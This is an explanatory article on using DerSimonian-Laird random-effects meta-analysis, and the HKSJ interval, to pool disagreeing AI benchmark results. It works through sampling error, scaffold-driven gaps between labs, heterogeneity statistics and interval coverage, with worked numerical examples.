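# DerSimonian-Laird random-effects pooling as a model for combining discrepant AI benchmark results

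## Why do AI evaluation results disagree, and what would one score have to say?

The DerSimonian-Laird method combines the results of several studies into one average with an interval of uncertainty around it. Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird published it in 1986 for clinical trials, where several hospitals may test the same drug and get different results. If the trials disagree by more than chance would explain, the method widens the interval. AI evaluation has a problem that looks similar. A language model gets one score on a science test, another on a programming test, and a third when somebody else runs the programming test, and readers want to know how good the model is. Whether the method can give them one number depends on what the AI results measure and why they disagree.

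### Scores and sampling error

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from Python software projects. The model edits the code, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. The score on either benchmark is the percentage of items the model gets right. An evaluation result is one score from one benchmark run under stated conditions, or one difference between two models' scores, and it corresponds to a single trial in medicine.

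Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve an item in one run and miss it in the next. Each repeat run uses a new seed, the number that fixes this randomness. On tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified, the model also needs a scaffold (often called a harness), which is software that gives it tools such as a command line and turns its outputs into actions.

Even if a model always answered the same item the same way, its score would depend partly on which items the benchmark's makers happened to write. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, hypothetical pool of similar ones. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on such a draw and the score on the whole pool. If every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n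 is the number of items. A model that gets 50% on 200 items therefore has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), which is about 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, from about 43% to 57%. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many items.

Repeat runs average out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the randomness in the choice of items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the same two sources of noise. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. Answering each item twice then cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and answering each six times cuts it by five ninths. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

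### Three kinds of disagreement

Evaluation results can disagree between repeat runs of one benchmark, between labs that run the same benchmark, and between different benchmarks.

Disagreement between repeat runs is the least worrying kind, though it can be surprisingly large. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks independently, tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with several prompts and randomness settings. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 items, those differences were not statistically significant, and Epoch saw about as much variation when it kept the implementation the same. A six-point gap between two GPQA Diamond scores may therefore be due to chance.

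Labs can get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. In October 2024 Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the benchmark 16 times and got a mean of 55% with a standard error of 3 points, so the gap is more than three standard errors. Both labs used the same questions, so luck in the choice of questions can explain little of the gap. Epoch attributes the gap to evaluation settings but could not say which, because those who report scores often leave out the prompt and the randomness setting.

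A more recent case is easier to diagnose. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives scores for the company's V4 Pro model on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, tested the same model in April 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) later reported those test results with standard errors.

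| Model | Benchmark | Developer's score | Independent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | GPQA Diamond | 65% | 55% ± 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond | 90.1% | 90.4% ± 2.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 80.6% | 73.6% ± 2.8 |

CAISI ran GPQA Diamond partly to check that its copy of the model worked, and the near-perfect match suggests that it did. The seven-point gap on SWE-bench Verified therefore probably comes from how CAISI and DeepSeek ran that benchmark. DeepSeek used an in-house scaffold with a command line and a file editor, and allowed up to 500 steps. CAISI used a standard agent from the open-source Inspect framework and a fixed budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', and lists the prompt, scaffold and budget as likely reasons. But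 we can't simply add seven points to every CAISI score. CAISI measured 79% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, less than two points below the 80.8% in DeepSeek's table, although with errors of this size the difference between the two gaps could be noise.

Changing only the scaffold can change a model's score substantially. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a collection of small games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% in its opening paragraphs and described the scaffold in a footnote. ARC Prize argues that the standard scaffold compares models on equal terms, while the other measures what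 a model can do with the features its provider built for it. Both scores are correct, but they have different estimands, the exact quantities they are meant to estimate. Their average, about 81%, would not describe any system that people run.

It is hard to say how common such gaps are. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports differences of up to 20 points between nominally identical evaluations, and adds that model providers disclosed the randomness setting less than a quarter of the time. Evaluations with the same benchmark name can also use different items and setups. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a version with 484 of the 500 items, on which scores rose significantly in February 2026 after Epoch upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits. Published scores can also change, and *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*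 (Forlini, 2026) reports that successive versions of OpenAI's announcement gave one rival model's mathematics score as 87.8%, then 78%, then 83%, all within about a day. OpenAI's spokesperson attributed "noise within a few percentage points" to the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run, but the rival model's score changed by more than that.

Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight leading models with its own and found no significant differences, with the largest gap being 2.8 points. Labs seem to agree fairly well when recent models answer multiple-choice questions, but much less well when a model has to act through a scaffold. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

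Different benchmarks disagree because they test different things, and their makers often wanted a test unlike the existing ones. OpenAI published Astra's results next to those of Claude Fable 5.1, a model from its rival Anthropic. Astra led by 10.0 points on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and by 2.3 on GPQA Diamond. It trailed by 7.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. That was the only individual capability benchmark with scores for both models on which Astra trailed. Yet Astra also trailed by 4.5 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite from an independent tester that selects its own benchmarks. Standard scaffolds and repeat runs would not remove a disagreement like this, since much of it may reflect real differences between the two models.

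### What meta-analysis assumes

In Epoch's comparison of eight models, developers had measured seven of the published scores themselves, and six of those seven were slightly higher than Epoch's. No single gap means much, but testing each model's gap separately is a poor way to detect a small difference that all the models share. Small medical trials pose the same problem, which researchers usually address with meta-analysis. They combine the results of separate studies in a weighted average, normally giving more weight to the more precise studies. What that average means depends on the statistical model used.

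Under the common-effect model, every result estimates one true value, and results differ only through sampling error. This suits repeat runs with identical settings, but it is a poor fit for the two SWE-bench Verified scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If DeepSeek ran all 500 items, its 80.6% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. A common-effect average with CAISI's 73.6% is then about 78.6%, with a standard error of 1.5. (This treats the two results as independent, which understates the standard error because the labs used largely the same items.) The average looks more certain than either result, because the seven-point gap between them does not widen its interval, and neither lab's set-up has any particular reason to produce that score.

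The random-effects model assumes that each result has its own true value, drawn from a distribution with a mean and a variance. The variation among these true values is called heterogeneity. To estimate it, the statistician measures how much the results scatter and subtracts the scatter expected from sampling error alone. The DerSimonian-Laird method is one way to do this. The model then includes the estimated heterogeneity in the uncertainty of the average. It also makes the benchmarks' weights more equal, because even a benchmark with thousands of items supplies only one draw from the distribution. For the same reason, reducing the uncertainty toward zero requires more benchmarks, not just more items in the existing ones.

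This procedure doesn't explain why the results differ. It also assumes that there is a distribution to draw from, which is easier to picture for hospitals testing one drug than for benchmarks whose makers meant them to be different.

### Three things a pooled score might mean

An interval is well calibrated if intervals made the same way contain the stated estimand as often as their confidence level implies, which is 95% of the time for a 95% interval. The intervals are too narrow if they contain it less often than that, and wider than necessary if they contain it more often.

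Even an ordinary results table can understate uncertainty. CAISI lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 100.0 ± 0.0 on OTIS AIME 2025, a set of 30 mathematics problems. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero when every answer is right, so a 95% interval built on it would have no width. Applied to similar problems, that interval would mean the model could never miss one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals calculated this way on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

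Readers can't judge an interval without knowing which kind of accuracy it is for, so stating this matters as much as stating the percentage. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar items. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they must allow for the choice of items. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The common interval, from Miller's formula, was valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

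The same choice returns when whole benchmarks take the place of items, and there a pooled score could answer three different questions.

A single score could give a model's average on a fixed panel, which is a named set of benchmarks, without making a claim about any others. For example, Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 on AutomationBench and Humanity's Last Exam averages (10.0 − 7.8)/2, or 1.1 points. The only uncertainty in this average comes from the error within each benchmark. The almost 18-point disagreement between the two results adds none, because the average describes only these two benchmarks.

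A single score could estimate the average result over all benchmarks similar to the ones tested. The tested benchmarks are then a sample, and a different sample would have given a different average, so disagreement between benchmarks has to widen the interval around the estimate. Whoever reports the score also has to define which benchmarks count as similar.

Estimating a model's likely score on a new benchmark requires a prediction interval, which must cover the true value for that one benchmark, not just the average of many. Adding more benchmarks makes the average more certain but doesn't reduce the variation between benchmarks. A buyer could be quite sure that Astra leads on average and still have to expect it to lose on the test that resembles the buyer's own work.

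## How does the DerSimonian-Laird method turn disagreement into a wider interval?

DerSimonian and Laird first used their approach on exam scores. Slack and Porter had pooled 23 studies of coaching for the SAT, the American college admission test, and concluded that coaching works. When DerSimonian and Laird reanalysed the same studies in 1983, they found that the gains depended heavily on study design (*Meta-Analysis in Clinical Trials Revisited*, 2015). Studies without a comparison group tended to show large gains, but studies that matched or randomised students showed gains too small to be of practical use. A single true effect could hardly explain such different results, so DerSimonian and Laird followed the statistician William Cochran, who in 1954 had split each study's result into a true effect, which varies between studies, and a sampling error.

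### Eight reviews of clinical trials

Medical researchers rarely pooled trials with formal statistics when DerSimonian and Laird published *Meta-Analysis in Clinical Trials* in 1986. The paper cites a search of 589 journal articles from 1982 that found only one that considered doing so. DerSimonian and Laird gathered eight published reviews, each combining several trials of one treatment, such as aspirin after a heart attack or antibiotics to prevent wound infections after colon surgery. Most of the reviewers had pooled their trials without first checking whether the treatment worked equally well in all of them.

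DerSimonian and Laird analysed two outcomes from one of the reviews, which made nine sets of trials in all. In five of them, sampling error alone would produce as much disagreement as they found less than one time in ten. The reviewers of the 26 antibiotic trials had concluded that the variation between trials was negligible, but their check treated all the trials as equally precise. When DerSimonian and Laird gave the more precise trials more weight, the disagreement was clear. Weighting also cut the probability of seeing so much disagreement by chance in the aspirin trials, from 65% to 12%.

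DerSimonian and Laird then proposed a way to include the disagreement in the average. Existing methods had to repeat a calculation until the answer stopped changing, but theirs needed a single pass through a few formulas, using only each trial's result and standard error.

### Two stages of sampling

Suppose there are k results. Call the observed result yᵢ, where i runs from 1 to k, and its standard error sᵢ. The model has two stages:

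θᵢ = μ + δᵢ

yᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ

In the first stage, each result's true value θᵢ comes from a distribution with mean μ and variance τ² (tau squared, the between-result variance). The deviation δᵢ is θᵢ − μ. In the second stage, the researcher observes θᵢ plus a sampling error eᵢ, which has variance sᵢ². If the deviations and errors are independent, the observed result has mean μ and variance sᵢ² + τ².

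Borenstein, Hedges and colleagues (2010), in *A basic introduction to fixed-effect and random-effects models for meta-analysis*, explain the two stages with a science aptitude test. A researcher wants the average score of first-year students at all Californian colleges, picks five colleges at random, and tests a random sample of students at each. A college's sample average can differ from the state average because of which students took the test and because the college itself is better or worse than most. In AI evaluation, items correspond to the students and benchmarks to the colleges, although nobody picks benchmarks at random from a complete list.

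The between-result variance, τ², includes real differences between results, but DerSimonian and Laird point out that it also includes the degree to which individual studies are biased. If one lab's scaffold inflates a model's score and another lab's scaffold lowers it, both distortions add to τ² and widen the interval. A bias that all the results share moves them in the same direction, so it shifts the interval away from the true value without widening it.

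### Measuring the disagreement

Suppose an evaluator runs two models, A and B, on the same five benchmarks and records A's lead over B on each in percentage points.

| Benchmark | A's lead | Standard error | Common-effect weight | Contribution to Q | DL weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 55% | 0.7 | 24% |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 14% | 6.7 | 21% |
| 3 | −2 | 2 | 14% | 11.7 | 21% |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 14% | 1.2 | 21% |
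| 5 | 16 | 4 | 3% | 7.8 | 14% |

The calculation starts from the common-effect model, in which A's true lead is the same everywhere. Each result gets the weight wᵢ = 1/sᵢ², so the five weights are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.0625, which add up to 1.8125. The weighted mean, m, is Σwᵢyᵢ/Σwᵢ, where Σ means the sum over all results. That gives 8.75/1.8125, or 4.8 points. Its standard error is 1/√Σwᵢ, or 0.74, and the 95% interval runs from 3.4 to 6.3.

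This interval is hard to believe. Three of the five leads lie more than two of their own standard errors away from 4.8, which should happen to about one result in twenty. Cochran's Q puts a number on the disagreement:

Q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − m)²

Each term in Q is the squared distance between a result and the mean, measured in that result's standard errors. A two-point gap adds four times as much to Q when the standard error is 1 point as when it is 2 points. The five terms add up to 28.0. If sampling error were the only source of disagreement, Q would average k − 1, which is 4, and would reach 28 or more about once in 80,000 sets of results.

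### From Q to the between-result variance

Next, we find the value of τ² for which the average Q would equal the Q we observed. For that we need the average value of Q when the true values differ.

The squared distance between yᵢ and the true mean μ averages sᵢ² + τ². Multiplying by wᵢ = 1/sᵢ² gives 1 + wᵢτ², and adding up all k results gives k + τ²Σwᵢ.

But nobody knows μ, so Q has to use m, which lies closer to the results because it comes from them. Replacing μ with m lowers the sum by exactly (Σwᵢ)(m − μ)². On average this reduction is Σwᵢ times the variance of m, which works out as 1 + τ²Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ. Subtracting it from the previous total gives the expected value of Q:

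E[Q] = (k − 1) + cτ², where c = Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ

Viechtbauer (2016) gives the same compact form in a set of training slides. The k − 1 is the part that sampling error produces, and cτ² is the part that heterogeneity adds. DerSimonian and Laird set E[Q] equal to the Q they observed and solved for τ²:

τ² = max{0, (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ)}

Statisticians call this a method-of-moments estimate. It uses only means and variances, so the true values don't have to follow a bell curve. In the example Σwᵢ² is 1.191 and c is 1.155, so τ² is (28.0 − 4)/1.155, or 20.8. Its square root, τ, is 4.6 points. If the true leads do follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within 4.6 points of the mean lead.

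The "max" is there because Q can fall below k − 1, and a variance can't be negative. When it does, the method sets τ² to zero and gives the same answer as the common-effect model. This is common in practice. Bowden, Tierney and colleagues (2011), in *Quantifying, displaying and accounting for heterogeneity in the meta-analysis of RCTs*, reanalysed 18 meta-analyses of cancer treatments, and six had a Q below k − 1.

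An estimate of zero for τ² is weak evidence that the results share one true value, especially when there are few results. If five equally precise results have true values whose standard deviation equals each result's standard error (τ = s), and both the true values and the measurement errors are normally distributed, the method still estimates τ² as zero about 26% of the time. It also often makes the opposite mistake. If all five results share one true value, Q exceeds 4 about 41% of the time, and the method widens the interval although there is no heterogeneity. DerSimonian and Laird warned in 2015 against using a test of Q to decide whether to combine studies, because such tests often miss heterogeneity and the decision can bias the conclusions. They had always intended the random-effects model to be used whether or not the test found heterogeneity.

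### When the standard errors are themselves uncertain

The derivation treats the weights as fixed, but researchers estimate them from the same data as the results. DerSimonian and Laird acknowledged this in 1986 and suggested that, in small samples, it might be better to calculate the variances from pooled proportions, or from proportions moved partway toward a pooled value.

Kulinskaya, Hoaglin and colleagues show in *A Q statistic with constant weights for assessing heterogeneity in meta-analysis* how much estimated weights can distort an estimate of heterogeneity. They reanalysed 15 small trials of exercise for people with heart failure. The usual weights gave a τ² of 0.79 and a significant test for heterogeneity (p = 0.03). Weights based only on the trials' sample sizes gave a τ² of 0.009 and a p-value of about 0.43. Most of this difference came from one trial, which had an unusually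 large effect and received 39% of the total weight under the usual weighting. In simulations, they found that DL was the most biased of the standard estimators when studies were very small, but that the estimators differed little once studies had around 100 participants.

Although most benchmarks have more than 100 items, this problem becomes serious when scores approach 100%. The usual formula gave GPT-5.5 a standard error of zero for its perfect score on 30 mathematics problems. The weight of that result would be 1/0, so the pooled average could not be calculated. Even without a perfect score, on 200 items a score of 95% gets more than five times the weight of a score of 50%, because p(1 − p) is smaller. A common-effect average of raw scores therefore gives more weight to benchmarks on which the model scores high, as does Q, which uses the same weights.

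### New weights and a new mean

Once there is an estimate of τ², the method calculates the average again. Each result now gets the weight

w′ᵢ = 1/(sᵢ² + τ²)

and the pooled mean and its standard error follow as before:

mean = Σw′ᵢyᵢ/Σw′ᵢ, standard error = 1/√Σw′ᵢ

In the example, the variances are now 21.8 for benchmark 1, 24.8 for each of the next three, and 36.8 for benchmark 5. The weights are 0.046, 0.040 (three times) and 0.027, and they sum to 0.194. The DL mean is 6.3 points, with a standard error of 2.27 and a 95% interval from 1.9 to 10.8. This interval is about three times as wide as the common-effect interval. It is probably still too narrow, because using the factor of 1.96 assumes that τ² is known, when it was estimated from only five results.

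The weights are also more even. Benchmark 1 falls from 55% of the total to 24%, and benchmark 5 rises from 3% to 14%. Benchmark 1 originally had 16 times the weight of benchmark 5 because their sampling variances were 1 and 16. Adding 20.8 to both variances reduces that ratio to 1.7.

The method changes the average as well as the interval. The mean rose from 4.8 to 6.3 mostly because the least precise benchmark showed the largest lead and its weight quadrupled. The new weights are right if this small benchmark was one more draw from the distribution, but they make the average more biased if it reached the evaluator only because its result was striking.

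One meta-analysis that Bowden and colleagues examined has this problem. It combined hazard ratios from 11 trials of chemotherapy for advanced lung cancer, where a value below 1 means that treated patients died at a lower rate. The common-effect estimate was 0.84, with an interval from 0.74 to 0.95. DL gave 0.77, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.99, so the treatment looked more effective but the evidence looked weaker. The largest and smallest trials were at opposite ends of the range of results. Bowden and colleagues thought that missing small trials with disappointing results might explain this, but the trials also covered 30 years and different kinds of chemotherapy. When they kept only the eight trials of one kind, the two estimates were much closer, at 0.73 and 0.70. DerSimonian and Laird said in 1986 that their method does not deal with unpublished trials. It doesn't deal with unpublished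 benchmark results either, so a developer that reports its model's best few small benchmarks would raise a DL average more than a common-effect one.

### How close the shortcut comes

The main alternative in 1986 was maximum likelihood, which estimates μ and τ² by finding the values that make the observed results most probable. It requires repeated calculation and, in the version DerSimonian and Laird used, assumes that both the true values and the errors follow bell curves. They ran both methods on all nine sets of trials. The table shows the results for four of the sets, converted to percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

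| Treatment | Trials | DL mean | Maximum-likelihood mean | DL τ | Maximum-likelihood τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cimetidine for duodenal ulcers | 8 | 38.9 (5.8) | 38.4 (5.3) | 11.7 | 9.8 |
| Steroids for alcoholic hepatitis | 9 | 7.5 (7.2) | 7.0 (6.3) | 14.4 | 10.6 |
| Antibiotics in colon surgery | 26 | 20.8 (2.6) | 20.8 (2.5) | 7.9 | 7.0 |
| Aspirin after a heart attack | 6 | 1.5 (0.8) | 1.4 (0.8) | 1.4 | 1.4 |

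The means barely differ, but the heterogeneity estimates differ more than DerSimonian and Laird suggest when they call the methods "quite similar". For the hepatitis trials, τ² is almost twice as large under DL. This raises the standard error of the mean by less than a point, because τ² is only one part of the calculation.

Maximum likelihood gives smaller values because it doesn't allow for the mean being estimated from the same data as the variance, and results always lie a little closer to their own average than to the true one. A modified version, restricted maximum likelihood, corrects for this and came closer to DL in most of the sets, with a τ of 13.3 points for hepatitis. DerSimonian and Laird also tried a simpler method that gave every trial equal weight, but it did badly. For deaths among heart-attack patients given anticoagulants, it estimated the benefit at 4.2 points with a standard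 error of 2.4, while the other methods all gave 2.9 with a standard error of 1.2. The larger trials had tended to find smaller benefits, and the simpler method gave them no more weight than the small ones.

Based on this evidence, DerSimonian and Laird recommended the shortcut because it gave much the same answers for far less work. They report that their paper had more than 12,000 citations by 2015, over half of them from the preceding few years.

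The agreement in these eight reviews doesn't extend to every dataset. *DerSimonian and Kacker (2007)*, a documentation page for the widely used statistics package metafor, applies several estimators to six results about low-dose aspirin in pregnancy. One trial of more than 9,000 women showed a small benefit, while the two largest benefits came from much smaller trials. On the scale of log odds ratios, maximum likelihood estimates τ at 0.002, practically zero. DL estimates it at 0.232, and the Paule-Mandel method, which recalculates the weights until Q equals k − 1, at 0.368. The estimated reduction in the odds of the bad outcome is 18%, 28% and 32% respectively. The usual 95% interval excludes "no effect" under the first two methods but includes it under Paule-Mandel.

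Six results give little information about τ², and the estimators differ in how much weight they give the small trials. Many sets of AI benchmarks are similar, with one or two large benchmarks and a few small ones. Part of the case for DL in 1986 was that it required little computation, but any laptop can now run all of these methods almost instantly. An evaluator who pools benchmarks with DL should therefore run at least one other estimator and tell readers if the conclusion changes.

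### Why I squared is not measured in points

Reports of meta-analyses usually include a statistic called I squared:

I² = (Q − (k − 1))/Q

with negative values set to zero. In the example it is (28.0 − 4)/28.0, or 86%. It estimates the share of the variation among the observed results that comes from heterogeneity, with the rest coming from sampling error. Higgins and López-López (2026), in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*, trace it to a 2002 proposal that aimed to avoid some drawbacks of the older measures, mainly the test based on Q and τ² itself. Q tends to grow with the number of results, and τ² depends on the units of measurement.

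I² depends on how precise the results are as well as on how much they differ, so an I² of 86% doesn't by itself mean that the results are very far apart, though people often read it that way. I² is equivalent to τ²/(τ² + s²), where s² is a typical sampling variance (about 3.5 in the example). If the true leads in the example kept the same spread, with a τ of 4.6 points, but every benchmark had only a quarter as many items, the standard errors would double and I² would drop to 60%. With four times as many items, I² would rise to 96%, even though Model A's advantage would be just as consistent as before.

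If the true leads vary with a τ of only 1 point and the typical standard error is 0.4 points, I² is again 86%. Yet for most purposes, leads that vary by about a point are consistent, unlike leads that vary by almost five. Large benchmarks have small standard errors, so they tend to produce high values of I² even when the differences are trivial. The labels that many researchers attach to I² (25% for low, 50% for moderate, 75% for high) don't help, since they were suggested with randomised trials in mind.

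When the results are in percentage points, τ is too, so a reader can use a statement such as "the leads typically vary by 4.6 points around their mean." DerSimonian and Laird came to prefer I² for measuring heterogeneity, arguing that τ² depends on the scale and has no absolute interpretation, which is a fair objection when the results are log odds ratios.

None of these statistics explains why the results differ. Bowden and colleagues also looked at 18 trials that gave chemotherapy before the main treatment for cervical cancer. I² was 62%, and the common-effect hazard ratio was 1.05, which suggests the chemotherapy had little effect. The trialists had planned in advance to group the trials by the length of the chemotherapy cycles. With cycles longer than 14 days, the hazard ratio was 1.25 (interval 1.07 to 1.46), so the treatment appeared to do harm. With shorter cycles it was 0.83 (0.69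 to 1.00), which suggests a benefit. A wider interval around 1.05 would have reflected the disagreement between trials better than a narrow one, but the difference between the two groups was more useful to know. A model that leads on programming and trails on science could get a similarly uninformative average.

DerSimonian and Laird had made a similar discovery about SAT coaching, and their 1986 paper recommends adding study characteristics to the model where the data allow. They found this difficult in practice because published reports often left out the necessary information. AI evaluations present the same difficulty when their reports omit prompts and randomness settings.

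### Why more items stop helping

Under the new weights, extra items alone can't bring the standard error down to zero. However precise a result becomes, its weight 1/(sᵢ² + τ²) can't exceed 1/τ². The k weights therefore sum to at most k/τ², and since the standard error is one over the square root of that sum, it is at least τ/√k.

For the five benchmarks, this floor is 4.6/√5, or 2.04 points, and the standard error is already close to it, at 2.27. If the evaluator quadruples the number of items in every benchmark and τ stays the same, the common-effect standard error halves from 0.74 to 0.37, but the DL standard error falls only from 2.27 to 2.11. If the evaluator instead put the same number of extra items into fifteen new benchmarks, with the same mix of precision and drawn from the same distribution, the DL standard error would halve to about 1.1. Similarly, testing every student at the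 five colleges would establish those five averages exactly but leave the researcher unsure about the rest of California.

The floor exists only because the estimate is meant to apply beyond these five benchmarks. If the evaluator wants A's average lead on these five only, the benchmarks form a fixed panel, and the natural estimate is the simple average, 7.0 points. If the errors are independent, its standard error is √(1 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 16)/5, or 1.08, and four times as many items on each benchmark would halve it.

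## Are the intervals wide enough, and what do they cover?

DL puts Model A's average lead over Model B between 1.9 and 10.8 points. This calculation assumes τ is exactly its estimated value, 4.6 points, but five results are compatible with a wide range of values. The Q-profile method, a standard way to get a confidence interval for τ², includes every value that would make the observed disagreement neither surprisingly large nor surprisingly small. Here it gives a range for τ of 2.9 to 19 points. The standard error of the mean lead is 2.27 points with DL's estimate of τ, but it would be 1.6 if τ were 2.9 and 8.6 if τ were 19.

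The coverage of an interval method is the share of its intervals that contain the true value, here the true mean. Underestimating τ² makes intervals too narrow, and this can lower coverage by much more than overestimating τ² can raise it, because a 95% interval can gain at most 5 percentage points. With few results, serious underestimates are common because DL often sets τ² to zero.

The problem is easiest to quantify when all k results have the same standard error, s. Whenever the DL estimate of τ² is above zero, adding s² to it gives the ordinary sample variance of the results. The standard error of the pooled mean is then their standard deviation divided by √k, the usual formula for an average of k measurements. Multiplying this by 1.96 makes the interval too narrow when k is small, because the standard deviation is itself an estimate. The right multiplier comes from the t-distribution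 with k − 1 degrees of freedom, and is 2.78 for five results, 4.30 for three and 12.71 for two. If heterogeneity is much larger than sampling error, an interval that uses 1.96 misses the true mean about 12% of the time with five results, 19% with three and 30% with two.

### How often DL finds an effect that isn't there

IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, tested DL on simulated trials of a treatment that has no effect on average. At the usual significance level, 5% of the pooled results should be significant by chance. Each meta-analysis combined 2 to 20 trials, which were all the same size in some scenarios and included some ten times larger than the rest in others. The simulated I² was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 90%, and each scenario had 10,000 meta-analyses.

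The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across the scenarios with some heterogeneity, for both the DL interval and its main alternative, the HKSJ interval.

| Trials | DL, equal sizes | DL, one large trial | HKSJ, equal sizes | HKSJ, one large trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6–25% | 13.8–30.9% | 4.7–5.4% | 6.5–9.2% |
| 3 | 5.9–17.5% | 13.7–22.1% | 4.7–5.6% | 7.1–10.7% |
| 5 | 5.7–12.7% | 11.6–14.5% | 4.7–5.5% | 5.3–9.9% |
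| 10 | 5.6–8.8% | 8.5–10% | 4.8–5.6% | 5.3–8.8% |
| 20 | 5.6–6.6% | 6.9–7.8% | 4.6–5.3% | 4.9–7.2% |

With five trials, DL's error rate ranged from 5.7% to 14.7%. The highest rate came from a mix of large and small trials that is not in the table. With two trials, the error rate exceeded 30% in the worst cases. For trials of equal size, the upper ends of the ranges are close to what the t-distribution predicts. DL was slightly too cautious only when there was no heterogeneity, with error rates of about 3% to 4%, because its estimate of τ² can then only be right or too high.

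DL performed worse when study sizes were unequal, even when heterogeneity was modest. AI benchmarks can differ in size by more than the tenfold ratio used in the simulations. For example, SWE-bench Verified has 500 items and OTIS AIME 2025 has 30.

IntHout and colleagues also compared the two intervals on 689 real meta-analyses, each with at least three studies, from reviews by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. DL gave a significant result in 315. Under HKSJ, 79 of those (25.1%) were no longer significant, while only 14 results became significant that were not under DL. The losses were heaviest in meta-analyses with at most five studies where the largest study was more than five times the size of the smallest, with 27 of DL's 50 significant results disappearing. Nobody knows how many of the lost findings were false, since a wider interval also misses some real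 effects, but the simulations suggest that a considerable number were.

### The HKSJ interval

HKSJ stands for Hartung and Knapp, and Sidik and Jonkman, two pairs of statisticians who proposed the interval independently. It keeps the DL mean and makes two changes to the interval around it. The first is to multiply by the t value instead of 1.96. The second is to check the standard error against the scatter of the results, using

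q = Σw′ᵢ(yᵢ − mean)²/(k − 1)

where w′ᵢ = 1/(sᵢ² + τ²), the DL weight. If the weights are right, q is about 1 on average. A larger q means that the results scatter more than the weights imply. The interval is

mean ± t × √q × standard error

For the five benchmarks, q is 1.54, and its square root is 1.24. Multiplying the standard error by 1.24 raises it from 2.27 to 2.81 points, and multiplying that by 2.78 gives a margin of 7.8. The interval around the mean of 6.3 runs from −1.5 to 14.1, compared with DL's 1.9 to 10.8, and the p-value rises from about 0.005 to 0.09. A's average lead is no longer clear, although the data and the estimate are the same.

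IntHout and colleagues give a medical example with the same outcome. In five trials of zinc for the common cold, the DL interval for the change in symptoms, −0.77 to −0.02, just excludes zero, which would mean no effect. The HKSJ interval, −1.02 to 0.24, includes zero.

When results are equally precise, the HKSJ formula reduces to the textbook t interval, so its coverage is exactly right if the true values and errors are normally distributed. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) supports this with a newer simulation, in which HKSJ coverage was almost perfect for 5 to 50 studies of similar size.

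The argument no longer holds when precision varies, because the weights then depend on the estimate of τ². With one trial ten times larger than the others, HKSJ's error rate reached about 10%, which is double the nominal rate but still much better than DL's in the same scenarios. IntHout and colleagues urge extra caution when there are five or fewer studies of very unequal size.

The other weakness of HKSJ is that q can be very small. If a few results happen to agree unusually well, √q can shrink the interval by more than the t value widens it. Veroniki and McKenzie (2024) show this in *Introduction to new random-effects methods in RevMan*, using trials of a programme against alcohol problems. The estimated τ² was zero, and the ordinary interval ran from −0.95 to 0.04. The HKSJ interval ran from −0.77 to −0.14, so the correction made a non-significant result significant, even though it is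 meant to add caution.

Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, recommend replacing q with 1 whenever it is less than 1, so that the interval is never narrower than the ordinary one. In their example of three studies of a genetic variant in children with arthritis, all the usual estimates of τ² were zero and q was 0.31. The ordinary and HKSJ intervals both excluded "no association", but the modified interval included it. In their simulations, the modification kept error rates close to or below 5%, even with very unequal studies. The modification makes no difference to the five benchmarks, because q is already above 1.

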